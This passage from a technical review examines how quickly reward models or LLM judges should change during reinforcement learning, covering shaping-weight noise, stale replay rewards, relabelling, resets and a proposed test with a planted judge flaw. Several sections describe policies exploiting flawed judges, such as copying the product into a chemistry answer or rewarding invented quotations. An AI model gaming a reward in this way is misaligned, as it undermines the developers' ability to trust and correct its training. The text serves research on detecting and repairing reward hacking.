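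The researchers trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers from GPT-5 Chat. Three other language models graded the students' answers against reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the grader. It helped in all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set, but these are far from independent because they share prompts and reference answers. The researchers used the same number of discriminator examples and updates with and without the pool, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

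They also tracked how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's latest one. Over 748 updates in one run, the standard deviation of this accuracy fell from 0.087 without the pool to 0.068 with it, and accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 0.894 and 0.903. Because each discriminator faced its own student, a steadier student could account for part of the difference.

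## Choosing how fast the judge may change

Every method for slowing a judge has a setting that controls the speed, such as the update rate of a moving average, the strength of a divergence penalty or the size of a pool of old answers. At one extreme the judge never changes, and at the other the policy always trains on the newest judge. Few experiments compare speeds across this range while keeping the rest of the training the same. One exception is *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model rewrites the rewards of a team of simulated agents during training.

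### Rewards that a language model keeps rewriting

In Simple Spread, the main task, three agents must cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. The environment gives a basic reward, and the judge adds reward shaping, which is extra reward for progress. Five fixed formulas measure how close the agents are to landmarks, how well the team covers them all, how well the agents avoid collisions, how spread out they are and how fast they move. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, reads an operator's instruction and gives each measure a weight between 0 and 5.

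The weighted sum of the five measures is called the potential Φ of a state. A step from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best, provided that Φ stays fixed. For example, without discounting, agents that pass through states with potentials of 1, 2 and 4 receive shaping rewards of 1 and then 2. The total is 3, which is the last potential minus the first. Any other route between the same two states gives the same total, so the shaping can't favour a bad route.

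If the weights double after the first step, the potentials become 2, 4 and 8. The second step now earns 4 and the total is 5. The last potential minus the first is 8 − 1 = 7, so the agents have lost 2 only because they were in the middle state when its potential rose from 2 to 4.

In these experiments the weights changed only between episodes (complete attempts at the task), so the total within each episode is still correct. But the agents learn from a replay buffer of the latest 5,000 episodes, which stores the rewards as they were calculated at the time. For example, two actions, A and B, might both lead to 10 points of basic reward later. A leads to a state whose potential was 4 under the old weights and is 1 under the new ones. B leads to a state with a potential of 2 under both, and the starting state has a potential of 0.

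Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential. Under the new weights, A earns 1 and leads to a state worth 9, while B earns 2 and leads to a state worth 8, so both total 10. But a stored step still records the old reward of 4 for A, so A's training target is 4 + 9 = 13. This makes A look 3 points better than B, although they are equally good.

Keddouri and colleagues compared four conditions. The first had no shaping. In the second, the language model wrote new weights before every episode. These weights varied because the operator's instruction changed at scheduled points and because the model's answers to the same instruction vary at random. The third condition applied a moving average with τ = 0.2 to these weights. In the fourth, the model wrote weights only once per training phase. Because F is linear in the weights, averaging them gives the same result as averaging the rewards.

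The agents trained for 100,000 episodes with QMIX, a form of deep Q-learning that estimates a value for each agent and combines these into a value for the team. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five random seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Shaping weights | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
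| New every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Moving average | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Frozen phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |

In Simple Spread, using new weights every episode was far worse than using no shaping. Success was 12.3 points higher with the moving average than without shaping, and 9.7 points higher with frozen phases. Both gains are statistically significant, but the difference between the two methods is not (p = 0.32).

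Slowing the changes mattered much less in the other tasks. The foraging agents have to pick up food together, which they almost never learned to do without shaping. All three kinds of shaping raised their success to about 95 per cent. In the StarCraft task, a battle between two teams of three marines, success was already close to 100 per cent. Changing the weights every episode lowered the average slightly, with results between 90 and 100 per cent depending on the seed.

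Keddouri and colleagues propose that the harm from changing rewards depends on how well the agents do without shaping. It would be small when the agents can't learn without shaping, and greatest when they are already fairly good but could improve. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only one task of each kind, and the tasks also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

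The damage in Simple Spread also depended on the learning algorithm. With VDN, which adds up the agents' values, success was 80.0 per cent without shaping, 75.2 with new weights every episode and 81.6 with the moving average. New weights every episode therefore lowered success by about 5 points, less than half the standard deviation between seeds, compared with 59 points with QMIX. The rewards changed just as often in both cases, so something about QMIX must have made it unusually sensitive to the changes.

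The study also had no condition that kept the shaping weights fixed throughout, so the gain over no shaping might come from the shaping itself. The moving average and the frozen phases might only avoid the damage that constant rewriting does.

### Noise between queries, not slow tracking

At an update rate of 0.2, a new instruction would be practically as sudden for the agents with the moving average as without it. The half-life is about 3 episodes, and the weights complete 99 per cent of any change within 21 episodes, in a run of 100,000. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that a gentle drift towards the operator's intent may act as a curriculum, but the change seems too fast for this to explain the moving average's success.

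The average doesn't solve the problem of stale rewards either. It catches up with a new instruction in 21 episodes, but the buffer still contains rewards from the old instruction for 5,000 episodes after the change, just as it would without the average. Freezing the judge in phases has the same problem after each phase boundary.

Both methods reduce the random variation between queries. At τ = 0.2, the moving average makes independent noise 3 times smaller, and querying only once per phase keeps the weights constant within the phase. This reduction in noise is therefore the most likely reason both methods helped.

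It is still surprising that noise could do so much damage, because the language model ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its answers vary little, and the shaping reward was only about 5 per cent of the size of the basic reward. If the weights vary randomly around a constant average, the variation should also average out in the stored rewards, leaving ordinary shaping with constant weights, which is harmless. The paper doesn't report how much the weights varied between queries. Repeating the every-episode condition at a temperature of zero, where the same instruction always gives the same weights, would show how much of the damage came from noise.

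Before the main experiment, Keddouri and colleagues tried six update rates in Simple Spread, with a single seed for each. The half-lives and noise factors below follow from the rates, and the last two columns give the percentage of successful episodes:

| Update rate τ | Half-life (episodes) | Noise smaller by a factor of | Best success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 14 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
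| 0.05 | 14 | 6.2 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 4.4 | 63.5 | 42.0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.4 | 85.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

As the rate changes, final success goes from 76 to 75, 42, 86, 57.5 and 85. If the rate controlled a trade-off between noise and lag, success should rise to a peak and then fall. A rate of 0.5, which barely reduces noise, did almost as well as the best rate and far better than 0.1, which reduces noise much more. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the result at 0.01 to slow adaptation, but even at that rate the weights complete 99 per cent of a change within 459 episodes.

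These jumps are too large to be measurement error. Each test covered 200 episodes, so a success rate near 80 per cent would vary by only about 3 points by chance. Differences between training runs are more likely to be the cause. Success rates across the five seeds of the main experiment, at τ = 0.2, had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, but runs at other rates may be much less repeatable. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sweep doesn't establish a best rate.

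The sweep also shows that late declines can be large. The run with τ = 0.3 lost 28 points from its peak. The paper later describes the results in the main comparison as best-checkpoint figures. If so, the agents with new weights every episode never did much better than 15 per cent, and the table leaves out any late declines in the other conditions.

### An attempt to retrain for new instructions

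These results don't measure how quickly the agents respond to an instruction, because success is defined as covering the landmarks, whatever the operator asked for. Keddouri and colleagues first tested responsiveness by giving a trained team ten different instructions without further training. The success and collision rates were identical for all ten, as they had to be, because the instruction affects only the reward and the agents never observe it.

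They then resumed training for 5,000 episodes with new weights that stayed fixed. Success fell from 80 per cent to 0 per cent with instructions to rush to a landmark, 0.5 per cent with instructions to avoid collisions, and 0 per cent with instructions to coordinate as a team.

Following the new instructions can't by itself explain the agents' failure. The team-coordination version gave the maximum weight of 5 to covering all the landmarks, which is how success was defined, and it still ended at zero. The new weights stayed constant for all 5,000 episodes, so the agents weren't learning from a changing reward. Keddouri and colleagues nevertheless regard the failure as the same instability they saw when the weights changed during training.

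One possible cause is the sudden change in every state's value. If a state's potential rises from 3 to 5, the value of every action in that state should fall by 2. The ranking of the actions should stay the same, but the network has to relearn values for all states at once, and errors while it does so can change the ranking. Restarting the training may also have done damage by itself. The paper reports no control run that resumed with the old weights, which would have tested this. A moving average at τ = 0.2 would hardly have helped, because it would have reached the new weights after about 20 of the 5,000 episodes.

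Keddouri and colleagues conclude from these results that a stable reward matters as much as a good one, and that developers should set an "update budget" for how often and how smoothly rewards may change. The experiment only partly supports this for learned judges. Freezing shaping weights is unusually safe because any constant set of them, even a badly chosen one, leaves the best policy unchanged. A constant flaw in a reward model, however, does change the best policy, and the longer the judge stays frozen, the longer the policy has to exploit the flaw.

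### When a flaw needs fixing at once

Suppose developers discover during training that the judge gives high scores to answers with invented quotations, and they correct the newest judge within hours. How soon the correction improves the policy depends on how the training method controls the judge's rate of change.

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen copy of the policy as the judge during each phase of training. The policy translates between chemical notations and descriptions, for example by writing a caption for a molecule. The reward is the log-probability that the judge assigns to the original molecule, given only the caption. After each phase, the improved model becomes both the new policy and the new frozen judge, and the two directions of translation swap roles.

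Performance in predicting reactions and in the reverse task kept improving over four such rounds. Kong and colleagues froze the judge to keep the reward stationary and left moving averages to future work, so their results don't show whether freezing the judge was better than changing it slowly.

Their judge also had a serious flaw. When the task was to work out which chemicals react to form a given product, the policy could earn a high reward by copying the product into its answer, because that made the product easy to reconstruct. Waiting for the next phase wouldn't have fixed this, so Kong and colleagues added a check that the answer consists of distinct, valid chemicals. An answer that passes gets a bonus equal to the absolute value of the lowest log-probability they had observed. If the lowest was −6, the bonus is 6, so a valid answer's total reward is normally above zero and an invalid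 one's never is.

With this check, the trained model gave exactly the right answer 32.3 per cent of the time. Without it, the model did so 15.7 per cent of the time, about half its score before this training. A simple rule outside the judge therefore prevented exploitation that freezing the judge did not, and such a rule can take effect at the next policy update.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) makes this a continuing process by adding penalties during training as the policy finds new exploits. For comparison, the researchers trained a new reward model on examples of the exploits they had already found. Policies exploited that model too, mostly in different ways, so researchers still need to look for new flaws even when they fix known ones quickly.

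**Validation.** Developers can also require each update to pass a test. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* does this for the policy. After each round, the judge that supplied the reward compares the new policy's answers with the previous policy's on 2,000 fixed prompts. Training stops if no checkpoint of the new policy wins at least 60 per cent of the comparisons.

In a test with four rounds, the best checkpoints won 63.5, 67.3, 65.1 and 57.7 per cent of their comparisons. In an outside evaluation by GPT-4, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 34.7 to 41.0 and then 44.9 per cent, before falling to 40.3 per cent in the fourth round, so the rule stopped training at the right time. A judge that is already being exploited is a poor test of whether to continue, and this one still rated the fourth policy above the third. A rule that required only a majority of wins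 would therefore have accepted the worse policy.

The judge does not undergo this test. It trains on pairs of answers from an older and a newer policy, with the newer policy's answer labelled as better. The program first discards pairs where the old judge strongly prefers the older policy's answer. If the newer policy invents more quotations because the judge rewards them, these pairs teach the next judge to reward them too. Each new judge starts from the original reward model. This prevents errors from building up in its weights, but would also undo a correction that developers made only to the latest version.

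A validation test for judges would be useful if it relied on human comparisons, but it could still block an urgent repair. Suppose a judge mishandles invented quotations, and 1 per cent of the test pairs involve them. Correcting the flaw can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a rule requiring a two-point gain would reject the repaired judge. The flaw needs its own test pairs, and the general test should check only that the repair hasn't made the judge much worse on other pairs.

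**Relabelling.** *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots on human choices between short clips of the robots' behaviour. Each time the reward model changed, it recalculated the reward for every step in the replay buffer. This removes the stale rewards that make fast changes harmful, without slowing the judge. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the stored reward of 4 would become 1 and the target would be correct again.

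Relabelling substantially improved performance over ten runs of a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Lee and colleagues note that earlier work handled changing rewards by learning only from fresh experience, which takes many more samples.

Keddouri and colleagues did not try relabelling, although it would have taken little memory or computing power. Their buffer holds up to 125,000 steps of Simple Spread. Storing the five measures for each step would take about 2.5 megabytes, and recalculating a potential takes five multiplications. Rescoring every stored answer with a reward model that has billions of parameters would take much more computing power, but developers could start with the answers that contain quotations.

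Relabelling stored data passes on the updated judge's corrections immediately, along with any new errors the update introduced. It matters less for language models that train only on newly written answers, because those answers have no old rewards to replace. It matters more for direct preference optimisation, where a stored pair keeps its winner and loser until it is relabelled.

After the reward is corrected, the policy still has the habits it learned from the flawed judge. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues periodically replace the policy with a moving average of its weights, then reset the average to the starting policy, without resetting the judge.

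They tested this on translation from French to German through English. The reward depends only on the German, so the English in the middle can drift into something that is no longer good English. After 50,000 steps the scores on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with reference translations, were:

| Method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
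| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Resets | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The first reset, at step 23,000, restored much of the lost English quality. German quality dropped slightly and recovered within 5,000 steps. The size of the English improvement is puzzling because an average with the reported decay of 0.99 per step lags by only about 99 steps, so it should have picked up nearly all of the drift. Perhaps the average changed less often than the description implies, or averaging removed noise that had damaged the English.

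A reset can speed up recovery from a flaw, but only if the developers fix the judge first. Otherwise the policy will learn to invent quotations again. The average must also predate the habit. If it doesn't, resetting to the starting policy is safer. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from there worked better than continuing.

A repaired reward function may fail under longer training, because the policy has more time to find flaws that the repair left behind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired reward functions for longer than during the repair. The longer training improved results in a simulated pandemic but worsened them in a simulation of glucose monitoring.

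### A test that measures both sides

The experiments with slow judges mostly report the policy's final quality, sometimes with a measure of stability. They don't report how long the policy goes on exploiting a flaw after someone has corrected it. A direct test could measure both stability and responsiveness in the same run:

1. Plant a flaw in the judge. For example, add comparisons in which any answer ending with "I hope this helps" wins.
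2. Train the policy until half of its answers end with the phrase.
3. Correct the newest judge with comparisons in which the phrase makes no difference or slightly worsens an answer.
4. Count the policy updates until the phrase is as rare as it was before training.
5. Throughout the run, use each version of the judge that supplies the reward to score a fixed set of answers without the phrase, and record how much the scores change between updates.

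The fixed answers must not contain the phrase, or the correction itself would count as instability. Since only gaps between scores matter, the program should subtract the average score for each prompt before it compares versions.

The correction also has to come at the same moment for every method. If half of the answers contain the phrase, a group of eight almost always includes some with it and some without, so the policy can learn from the difference. If 99.9 per cent contain it, fewer than one group in a hundred includes an answer without it, and recovery will be slow however quickly the judge changes.

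A calculation with invented numbers shows what the results might look like. Say the flaw adds 1 point to an answer's score and the phrase has a real cost of 0.2 points, so the reward stops favouring it once less than 0.2 of the flaw is left. Each version of the newest judge also has an independent random error of typically 0.3 points:

| Source of the reward | Judge updates until the phrase stops paying | Typical change in a fixed answer's score per update |
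|---|---|---|
| Newest judge | 1 | 0.42 |
| Moving average, τ = 0.2 | 8 | 0.06 |
| Moving average, τ = 0.01 | 161 | 0.003 |
| Copy every 200 updates | 1 to 200 | 0, then 0.42 at each copy |

Developers who know about the flaw can avoid the wait of 161 updates by copying the newest, repaired judge over the slow one. This also copies the newest judge's random error of 0.3 points, half of which remains 69 updates later. A temporary penalty on the phrase would avoid the wait without copying this error. The long wait therefore matters most for flaws that the newest judge has learned to correct without anyone noticing, so the test should include runs in which nobody intervenes.

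The count in step 4 will be higher than these figures, because the policy needs time to lose the habit after the reward has changed. Subtracting the count for a policy trained on the newest judge gives the delay that the slow judge adds. The difference could be negative if the newest judge is so noisy that the policy trained on it learns slowly.

The test should include both a common and a rare planted flaw, because a judge trained with a divergence penalty may correct the common one within a few updates and the rare one only after hundreds. It should use several random seeds and include control runs in which nobody corrects the judge, in case the phrase becomes less common for some other reason. For a system like that of Keddouri and colleagues, the equivalent test would switch the instruction to avoiding collisions, count the episodes until collisions become less frequent, and track how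 many landmarks the agents cover.
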